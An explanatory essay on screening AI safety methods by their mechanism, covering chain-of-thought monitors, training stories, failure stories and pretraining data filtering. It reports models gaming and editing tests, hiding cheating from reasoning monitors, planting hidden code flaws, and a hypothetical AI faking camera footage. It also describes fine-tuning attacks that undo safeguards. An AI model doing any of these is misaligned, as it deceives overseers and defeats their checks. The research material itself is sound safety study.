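# Judging from mechanism whether an AI safety method will work before testing it

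## What it means to screen a safety method before testing it

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A safety method is a way of training a model, overseeing its work or editing the finished network to make the model behave as intended. Testing a method on a capable model takes money and time, and for some methods a real trial would be dangerous or impossible. So before the main experiment, researchers usually do a plausibility screen, in which they use what they know about training and the insides of neural networks to judge whether the method's mechanism could produce the effect its proposers promise.

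Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. A model whose task is to make a program pass its tests may write there that it will recognise the tests and return the expected values without solving the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time when the task is impossible. One proposal is to have a second model, the monitor, read every chain of thought during training and subtract points whenever it finds a plan to cheat. Screening this proposal before testing it means asking how subtracting points would make the model safer.

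The proposer presumably reasons that the penalty makes written plans to cheat rarer, that a model that does not plan to cheat does not cheat, and that cheating therefore falls, including where no monitor is reading. This is a mechanism claim, a stated chain of causes from what the method does to the safer behaviour. The penalty will almost certainly make written plans to cheat rarer. But it is a guess that the model will cheat less as a result, because it could also avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it.

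A screen can end in three verdicts: drop the method, test it, or rework it. Dropping makes sense when some link in the chain contradicts what researchers already know and no modest change repairs it. A method earns a test when every link could hold and an experiment can settle the doubtful ones. Reworking is for cases where the aim is sound and one link is weak but replaceable, and the monitor proposal probably belongs here. A researcher could, for instance, penalise the cheating itself, in the submitted code, and leave the chain of thought alone. (Somebody then has to recognise cheating in code, which is a new doubtful link, though a more familiar one.)

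A screen identifies the step most likely to fail, so it also helps researchers choose the first experiment. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a grading prompt for this skill. A language model receives a short alignment proposal and has to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment to "de-risk" it, one that a full-time researcher could finish in about a week. On the prompt's scale, an uninformed outsider's plan scores 0 and a median alignment researcher's plan scores 50. If a small first test takes a week, a screen is worth doing only if it takes much less time, such as a few hours or a day of thought.

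Passing the screen doesn't mean anyone should adopt the method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) mentions the proposal to build only AI at the 2010 level. The mechanism would work, since such systems cannot cause a catastrophe, but developers would lose so much performance that many would ignore the rule. A method also doesn't have to be very reliable to deserve a test. Suppose ten methods each fail with probability 0.1 and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, but if they are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a method that fails under different conditions from the others over a more dependable one that fails when they do.

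### What training does to a model

Judging a mechanism claim takes some acquaintance with how training works. A neural network consists of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, its weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process, learning algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes. The standard algorithm is gradient descent. It measures the error as a single number, the loss $L$, works out for every weight which small change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in that direction:

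$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. The rule contains no term for why an output was wrong or what any weight means.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers can then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Most proposed safety methods act during fine-tuning, where a run costs far less than in pre-training.

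Reinforcement learning works from scores, without worked examples. The model produces an output, something or someone gives that output a number, the reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In its simplest form the update moves the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) \,\big]$$

where $y$ is an output that the model produced, $p_\theta(y)$ the probability it gave to that output and $r(y)$ the reward. The only thing in this expression that carries the developer's wishes is $r(y)$. If a correct solution and a clever cheat earn the same reward, training encourages both alike. And if $y$ includes the chain of thought, the same push applies to the reasoning text, which is how the monitor's penalty would reach it.

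The reward can come from an automatic check, as in mathematics or programming, or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Those predictions serve as the reward. The safety rationale, according to Dung and Mai, is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes safer outputs more likely. They note that this assumes raters can recognise good performance and the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. Their paper screens seven techniques this way, without experiments, and compares them against seven general conditions for failure. Its main conclusion, which they call tentative, is that many of the failure conditions are common to several techniques.

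A trained model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, but activations change with the input, so they are a natural place to look for signs of what the model is computing at a given moment.

Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs that its training did not contain. Nearly every safety method depends on it, because developers cannot train a model in situations where it could do serious harm. Good performance in training is a poor guide to how a model generalises. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. That cue helps with photographs of anglers holding their catch, but not with photographs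 of fish in the sea.

### Two senses of "mechanism"

People use the word "mechanism" for two different things that are easy to confuse. It can mean the way a training procedure changes a model, including which outputs receive a score, how the score enters the update, and what data the model sees. People design all of this and can read it in the code. It can also mean the learned mechanism, which is the computation that the trained network performs and which nobody wrote. Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they don't understand what the network has learned.

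An example from the same review shows how far apart the two can be. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, even though the task was trivial and the training procedure was fully known. Many settings of the weights can produce the same score, and researchers cannot tell from the update rule alone which of them training will reach.

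For the monitor proposal, the researcher understands the training side almost completely. The penalty enters the reward and makes text that the monitor recognises less probable. But she does not know what role that text plays in this particular network. The written plan may be part of the computation that leads to cheating, in which case suppressing the plan should also suppress the cheating. Or the network might cheat anyway, in which case the cheating would continue without the written plan. The claimed mechanism depends on the first possibility, and nothing in the design of the training procedure ensures it.

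Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by reverse-engineering trained networks. In their review of the field, Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers understand a network's decision-making when they know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They list predicting behaviour in new situations as an open problem. A screen is therefore usually much more reliable about what a method will reward or penalise than about what the model will become.

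### What makes a test costly

Screening is useful because tests cost money and their results can't always be trusted. The most obvious expense is computing power, or compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers can't build a new one to test every idea. Instead, they fine-tune existing models, or work on small ones and hope that the results carry over.

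A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme gives actual prices for the small end, and it is also the best argument against too much screening. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model acts as teacher to a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

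$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours because the models were small.

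AI researchers call an intuitive sense of which ideas will work "research taste", and a plausibility screen is largely an attempt to turn that sense into explicit steps. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. The results offer some direct support for this, since the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. A strict screen by those researchers would therefore have rejected some working methods.

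Still, the study's problem was unusually well suited to brute force. Anthropic chose it because it has a single objective score, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. Even so, the agents gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer without using the teacher. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of querying the model was to blame, so this isn't strong evidence that the method fails at scale. The $18,000 experiment therefore gave an answer for two small models but left open whether the method works on the large one.

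The score in that study is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the behaviour that researchers want, and more funding would not remove the need for proxies. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because that would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm and observing what it does. Researchers instead run honesty tests, study models that they have deliberately made to misbehave, or take readings from activations, and then judge how much they can infer about alignment from the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

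To decide whether a good score on a proxy means anything, a researcher has to reason about why the method produced it. Screening the method before the test requires the same reasoning about mechanism, so skipping the screen postpones that work. The reasoning is fallible both before and after the test. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing which research directions to pursue among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* calls "humans think about it" a comparatively underpowered way to evaluate ideas.

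### Plausibility as evidence

Epidemiologists argued about how much a believable mechanism should count long before AI researchers did. In January 1965 the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill spoke to the Royal Society of Medicine about when a doctor may conclude that a feature of the workplace causes an illness associated with it. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine considerations: the strength of the association, consistency, specificity, timing, a dose-response relationship, plausibility, coherence with known facts, experiment, and analogy with other cases. None was a requirement, and none could settle the matter alone.

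Hill put plausibility sixth. A believable biological route is helpful, he said, but doctors cannot demand one, since what seems plausible depends on the "biological knowledge of the day". He recalled a nineteenth-century prize essayist who ridiculed the inference that a traveller with typhus had caught it from vermin on the bodies of sick passengers aboard an emigrant ship. Body lice do carry typhus. A mechanism that seems plausible can also be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light needed to travel through, until experiment and then special relativity forced them to abandon it.

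Hill's doctors were better placed than a researcher with a new safety method. They already had an association to examine, sometimes a very large one, and plausibility was one of nine considerations. Before the main experiment, the researcher has no association to examine and has to judge mostly from mechanism, in a field where little is yet known about learned mechanisms.

Hill's list nevertheless separates plausibility from coherence, which helps with the verdicts. An association lacked plausibility, for Hill, if nobody knew how the cause could produce the effect, and he would not dismiss it for that. It lacked coherence if the causal explanation seriously conflicted with well-established facts, and he did count that against it. Similarly, researchers have reason to rework a safety method or run a small test when nobody can say how it would work, and reason to drop it when it could work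 only if something we know about training were false. Researchers who treat a missing explanation as a contradiction will repeat the essayist's error.

Judgments of plausibility also depend on each researcher's prior beliefs, a point that *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* credits to the epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland. It also cites the statisticians Cox and Wermuth, who say that a relationship predicted in advance is much more convincing than one explained afterwards, when a plausible story is easy to find. If a researcher writes down her verdict on the monitor proposal before the training run, and which link she expects to break, the run can contradict her prediction.

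## Writing down how a method is supposed to work and looking for ways it fails

To predict which step in a method's mechanism will fail, a researcher has to write down each step and then look for ways it could fail. Two alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, have published procedures that together cover both tasks. Both had in mind AI far more capable than today's, and neither meant his procedure as a quick way to sort ordinary experiments, so researchers who want to screen methods before testing them have to adapt what they borrow.

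### Stating the mechanism claim

In 2021 Hubinger proposed that anyone with a plan for building safe advanced AI should write it up as a "training story". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) defines its two parts. The training goal describes the internal mechanism the finished model should have. The training rationale explains how and why training would produce a model with that mechanism.

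The goal has to describe a mechanism because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues list some things a large language model might be: a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator that picks a person to imitate, a predictor of the world, an agent that pursues long-run predictive accuracy, or a deceptive agent trying to gain power. Any of these could predict text well, but they would behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

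Their own plan is to use a language model as a predictor, for instance to predict what human safety researchers would write. The training goal is a model that only predicts observations and has a fixed, physical conception of how people collected its data. The rationale is that pre-training on text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that tools for inspecting networks may deal with the remaining risk. Writing the plan out this way makes it clear that the rationale is weaker than the goal, because the goal is quite specific while the rationale relies on a judgement of likelihood and a hope that the tools will work.

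The monitor proposal's goal, "a model that does not cheat", specifies how the model should behave but not what should happen inside the network. The goal could require that the network never compute a plan to cheat, or it could allow such plans as long as a learned aversion overrides them. The proposer would need a different rationale for each.

In *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, a participant in a 2022 summer research programme applied the format to several older proposals, without Hubinger's vetting. One proposal was to train agents in an environment where cooperation benefits them. The participant could find no account of an internal algorithm that would make the cooperation robust, and concluded that the proposal lacked a proper training goal. Another proposal was to train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. Applying the format to it revealed little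 that Hubinger's earlier assessment had missed, but it made the goal clearer, which suggested experiments with toy models. The format seems to help most when a proposal has no real goal.

### Four questions for a proposal

Hubinger made that earlier assessment a year before he introduced training stories. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on four criteria:

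- **Outer alignment:** if the model really did pursue the objective that developers train it on, would we like the result?
- **Inner alignment:** how does the training ensure that the model pursues that objective and not some other one?
- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this training without losing the lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

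The proposal to build only AI at the 2010 level fails the last of these. Hubinger rejects "do nothing" for a similar reason, since it adds no danger but doesn't reduce the risk from everyone else's AI. The two alignment criteria correspond to the two senses of "mechanism", because outer alignment depends on the training procedure and inner alignment depends on the learned mechanism.

One proposal is to train agents where cooperation is advantageous and have people inspect the result with transparency tools, which help them see what a network computes. On outer alignment, Hubinger points out that rewarding agents for following human instructions could produce agents that accept correction, or agents that follow instructions only to gain resources. Agents that learn to cooperate with each other also might not cooperate with people, much as people might not cooperate with very different aliens.

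On inner alignment, he thinks the inspection could plausibly catch a model that has learned a crude proxy for the objective, but he doubts it would catch a deceptive model actively trying to fool the tools. He suggests making the checks part of training so that deception never develops. Training agents in complex environments could also cost far more than training a model on text, though that wouldn't matter if text alone can't produce powerful systems. Someone would also have to design an environment that rewards every skill people want from the AI. The proposal seems to need reworking, mainly in when the inspection happens.

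### Christiano's procedure

People who write training stories usually want the method to work, so someone also needs to look for ways it could fail. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that he alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

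1. Propose a training algorithm that deals with the failures found so far.
2. Tell a failure story, in which people apply the algorithm as designed and still get an egregiously misaligned model, or one that can't compete with models trained without the safeguard.
3. Add detail about what the model has learned, how it deceives people and how the algorithm runs, until the story either contradicts itself or known facts, or still makes sense after a good deal of this.
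4. If the story collapses, look for another one. If it stands, revise the algorithm or replace it.

When Christiano can't think of a failure story, he makes the algorithm more precise so that it is easier to find flaws in. If it survives, he would implement it and test it in practice. If every algorithm fails and he has no new ideas, he goes back over the failure stories and may write down an assumption about the world that rules some of them out. He may also try to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success.

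Christiano counts a failure story as "plausible" if it contradicts nothing he knows about the real world, however unlikely it is. In Hill's terms, he requires only coherence. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked in the comments how compelling a story has to be before Christiano goes back to designing algorithms, Christiano replied that he treats a story as basically plausible until it is proven implausible.

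### Three algorithms and their failure stories

Christiano's first example is an AI that observes the world through cameras and learns from human feedback. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any given action. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose videos would earn high ratings.

In the failure story, the predictive model predicts events better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model predicts but people don't notice, and can use that influence to feed the cameras convincing fake footage. The fake footage can look better than any real outcome, so the search selects a plan that produces it. Christiano adds details to check whether the story is consistent. The AI might edit configuration files to open security holes that nobody understands, or send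 an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. He finds no contradiction and concludes that human feedback can't handle the worst case.

In 2021, Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. Part of it has since happened. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he refers to a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. People noticed that attempt, but in his 2021 story the raters cannot see it.

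The natural fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. Iterated amplification is one way to do this. Hubinger writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who answers questions with access to a model $M$. In the imitation variant, developers repeatedly train $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, and each round makes the assisted person more capable. In the limit, $M$ behaves like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Reaching that limit would take infinite data and an infinitely large model, so even a good argument about the tree supports only a weaker claim about any model that developers could build.

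In Christiano's failure story for this family of algorithms, which also includes AI safety via debate, the AI gains knowledge that people and their assistants cannot. It watches many videos, and gradient descent finds a good model of physics. That model also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on somebody's computer, and these predictions are economically valuable. The search that found the model was too large to split into pieces that an assistant could check. If the developers refuse to use the model, they lose to competitors who do. If they use it, the AI may again choose a plan in which computers outside their view end up hacking the cameras, and the assistants cannot find out.

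Imitative generalisation is an attempt to remove that dilemma. Developers would no longer let gradient descent find a model of the world that nobody understands. They would search for a description of the world that people can understand and use to make the same predictions themselves. Christiano leaves the algorithm vague, but its objective is roughly to find the description $z$ that maximises

$$\log p(z) + \log p(D \mid z)$$

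where $p(z)$ is how plausible people find the description beforehand and $p(D \mid z)$ is how well they can predict the data $D$ with its help.

In his failure story here, which is odder, the AI has learned to simulate the world atom by atom, and the data can be read straight off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores them. Any description that predicts the data must then contain all the facts about atoms. Including the facts that people care about, such as how atoms make up a camera or a burglar, adds claims to the description, which lowers $\log p(z)$. It does not raise $\log p(D \mid z)$, because the atoms already predict the data. The search therefore leaves those facts out, and people still can't tell whether the camera shows the truth.

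Christiano found the story inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed low-level simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the story doesn't depend on the AI simulating atoms. The AI will have to reason about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien to people. With that change, the story is possible again and presents the same difficulty. Christiano concluded that it could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

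A contradiction in a failure story therefore counts in the method's favor only if the story depends on the contradictory detail, and here it doesn't. The same check applies to stories about why a method will work, since a proposer who finds an error in her claim about the mechanism can often repair it just as easily.

### A full example: removing dangerous text from the training data

The same procedure works for a less exotic method. Suppose a developer plans to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and doesn't want it to help people build biological weapons. One proposal is to delete text about dangerous biology before pre-training. The training goal is a model that lacks the knowledge, and the rationale is that a model cannot know what it has never read. The mechanism claim has four links:

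- the knowledge comes from the training data;
- the filter finds the text that carries it;
- the remaining text does not restore it;
- nobody supplies it later.

Precise facts, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, almost certainly come from the data the filter is meant to remove. It is doubtful that dispositions such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime do, because a model can pick those up from all sorts of text. Any filter will miss something, since pre-training data contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, and a dangerous passage may sit inside an otherwise harmless document. A more capable model might also work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains, so the filter's effect should depend on the model.

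The chain should break at the last link. Whoever has the weights can train the model further on the missing material, or paste a scientific paper into the prompt. The screen can't settle how much further training this would take. A reasonable verdict is to test the method with a narrower promise, that the model will lack the knowledge and be costly to teach. (Anyone who writes this screen now can look up the answers, so its success is weak evidence of foresight.)

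In the main experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. To build the filters, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could serve as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. The stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The gentler filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those the classifier labeled harmless.

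The standard test has four answers per question, and always picking the longest one scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. On that version the filtered models scored at about chance, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. So at this scale the knowledge did come from the data, and a crude filter caught enough of the relevant material.

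In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short French phrases inside English documents. A filter that removes only whole documents can miss such phrases, so they also tested filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge because models of the size they could train are too weak for any test of truly dangerous skills. When they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

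Both factors grew with model size, from 61 million weights upwards. This is some evidence against the worry that larger models would reconstruct the missing subject from the rest of the data. It isn't strong evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and much better at inference.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false biology documents, but this brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They had reasoned that if removing true documents helps, adding false ones should help more. In theory incorrect biology cannot teach a model correct facts, and an earlier small demonstration by Anthropic's alignment team had succeeded. The researchers suspect that the text about biology adapted the models to the subject just enough to exploit shortcuts in the tests. Few people screening this idea on paper would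 have predicted that, and the failure may lie as much in the test as in the method.

### Where the chain broke

Attackers can supply the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the main rival safeguard but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

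This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is little in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They put more hope in the scarcity of good data, since the test and document collection they used cost its creators over $200,000.

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with an unlearning method, which scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion weights, restoring the unlearned model took 13 times fewer tokens than restoring the one trained with medical tokens replaced. But as models grew, the compute an attacker needed fell as a share of the original training compute for every method, and it fell fastest for unlearning.

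Any such figure also depends on the attacker's skill. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pre-training, cites work in which stronger fine-tuning settings substantially reduced the durability reported in earlier studies. The 10,000 steps therefore apply to one kind of attack, and a better attacker may need fewer.

Supplying the knowledge in the prompt is easier still. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract first. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's activations on harmful text, stopped models from using the abstract. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, every defence they tried failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

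The screen's distinction between facts and dispositions was also correct. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents but not propensities, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

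Mechanism-based reasoning did worse with the popular objection that filtering leaves a model unable to refuse dangerous requests, because it has to know what dangerous material looks like. Dropping filtering for this reason would have been a mistake. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused hardly any ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think the model only needs to tell tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't, which is much easier than recognising toxicity.

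The screen correctly identified where the method would break, but it could not have predicted how many steps of fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. The four links don't imply that it takes more than 10,000 steps rather than 100, and a developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know which it is.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about Christiano's procedure is that it sets the bar too high. Any algorithm presumably goes wrong under some conditions, so a search for failure stories will reject methods that would have worked. Data filtering, for example, would immediately fail an equivalent test for misuse, since someone can always paste a paper containing the filtered information into the prompt, but it is still a useful layer of protection.

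Christiano accepts that it may be impossible to find a strategy with no plausible failure story, and calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns. He has three reasons for setting the bar there anyway. It is often quicker to think of one failure than to work out how an algorithm behaves in practice. Simple toy cases are legitimate tests, because the algorithm is supposed to work in those too. And an algorithm that holds up against a wide range of failure stories has a good chance of working on future AI that nobody can yet describe. He put the chance of finding such a strategy at 25–50%, and said it would be crazy to be confident based on the intuitions behind that number. If the search fails, he expects it to turn up hard cases that show where the difficulty lies.

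These are good reasons for someone looking for a method that works whatever neural networks turn out to be like, but weaker ones for someone deciding which methods are worth testing. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano himself guesses that existing methods have only a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and thinks they could in principle be enough otherwise. Rejecting every method that fails in the worst case would have ruled them all out. When deciding what to test, it is better to use a possible but not especially likely failure to choose the first experiment than to reject the method.

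Critics also object that the imagined models are unrealistic. Christiano agrees that real networks won't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of physics or a list of axioms. But he expects powerful models to take steps that resemble deduction or physical modelling, and doubts that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. He also says he has seen no alignment scheme that relies on complexity.

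The refusal result is a partial counterexample. Filtering worked better there because of a detail of what the network had and hadn't trained on, which no idealised reasoner would have suggested. Missing a lucky detail like this does little harm when searching for guarantees, but when screening methods it can lead us to reject a good one.

The last objection is that nobody can establish on paper that an algorithm works. Christiano mostly agreed. He expected at best some convincing arguments and a few years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, and said that experiments could still turn up failures nobody anticipated. Experiments would also be needed to answer questions that the argument leaves open, such as whether an aligned version of a system costs 1% more than the ordinary one or a hundred times as much. He expected practical work to eventually outweigh theory by orders of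 magnitude, and gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that empirical work was all that mattered. He therefore wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel.

He has since moved further towards studying how AI systems actually behave. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says that in a 2016 essay on alignment he underrated scientific understanding compared with developing new methods. He now thinks such understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for the most promising new approaches. The footnote doesn't retract the 2021 procedure. He still favours some ambitious theory, and has returned to lead ARC's search for mechanistic explanations of what networks do. He gives the most ambitious goals of that search about a 10% chance of success before superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

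## Predicting what a reward will teach: the case of monitored reasoning

The monitor proposal's doubtful assumption was that fewer written plans to cheat would mean less cheating, and OpenAI researchers tested it in 2025. A year later, a group at Google DeepMind published a rule for predicting from the reward, before any training, when a model will learn to hide its reasoning. The rule gets the OpenAI result right but misses some cases, mostly ones where the reward looks harmless.

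### A monitor inside the reward

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, first used a monitor only to observe. While OpenAI trained what was then its most advanced reasoning model on programming tasks, an older model, GPT-4o, checked for attempts to pass the tests without doing the work. Two kinds of cheating had spread to nearly every task, and both were easy to count afterwards with a simple text search. A monitor that read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions caught 95% of these cases, while one that saw only actions and final outputs caught 60%. Results this good make it natural to want to include the monitor's verdict in the reward.

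For that experiment, the researchers trained a less capable model to repair small codebases until all the tests passed. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it no longer passed once they reversed those edits. The baseline model earned reward only for passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training continued, but it wrote about this so openly that halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case.

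Another model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. The monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions. This model solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. The model's reasoning before it cheated looked like ordinary planning.

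The mechanism claim was partly right, since the penalty reduced cheating somewhat, but the penalty also removed the evidence of the cheating that remained. Baker and colleagues could see this only because they had built tasks where they could count cheating without the monitor. A developer without such a count would have seen only that the monitor had stopped flagging cheating.

A pilot run that stopped early in training would have made the method look effective. In a further comparison, Baker and colleagues let each model try a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalised model found more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed low.

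Josh Levy raises a reasonable objection to reading too much into this result. In a comment reported in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an overview of the debate, he points out that the monitor could not see the model's actions, so the model only had to clean up its reasoning and could still cheat openly in its actions. If the monitor had seen both, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places. Baker and colleagues left out the actions on purpose, to study pressure on the reasoning alone, and they acknowledge that cheating this simple was only possible because of that choice.

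The same overview describes an Anthropic experiment that gives Levy's objection some support. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant hidden flaws in code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when the monitor checked only the code, and to argue that the flaw was harmless when the monitor checked both the reasoning and the code. When it faced both monitors, it couldn't use reasoning to do better without alerting one of them. But Baker and colleagues expect the ability to cheat without legible reasoning to grow as models improve, so a pair of monitors that works on one model may not work on its successors.

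### Sorting rewards before training

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), the Google DeepMind group, set out in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* to predict such results without training anything. They split the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. With $c$ for the chain of thought and $o$ for the output:

$$R(c, o) = R_{\text{out}}(o) + R_{\text{cot}}(c)$$

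Before training, a researcher classifies the two parts of the reward as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training will reduce monitorability when the parts are in conflict, leave it unchanged when they are orthogonal, and improve it when they are aligned.

To classify a reward, a researcher can ask whether a model that does whatever earns the most output reward would gain or lose by writing openly about how it does it. A simple way to put this in symbols is to take some way of working, $b$, that earns a high $R_{\text{out}}$, and compare two texts that could accompany it. One, $c_{\text{open}}$, describes $b$ frankly, and the other, $c_{\text{hidden}}$, leaves out the part a monitor would look for:

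$$\Delta(b) = R_{\text{cot}}(c_{\text{open}}) - R_{\text{cot}}(c_{\text{hidden}})$$

The two parts are aligned if $\Delta(b)$ is positive, orthogonal if it is zero, and in conflict if it is negative.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing its reasoning entirely in capital letters. A frank plan to cheat and an evasive one are equally easy to write in capitals, so $\Delta$ is zero, and a monitor should be able to read the model's reasoning as well as before.

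A reward for writing out every intermediate result in a math problem is aligned with an output reward for correct answers. The model needs those results to reach the answer, and it gets more reward for showing them.

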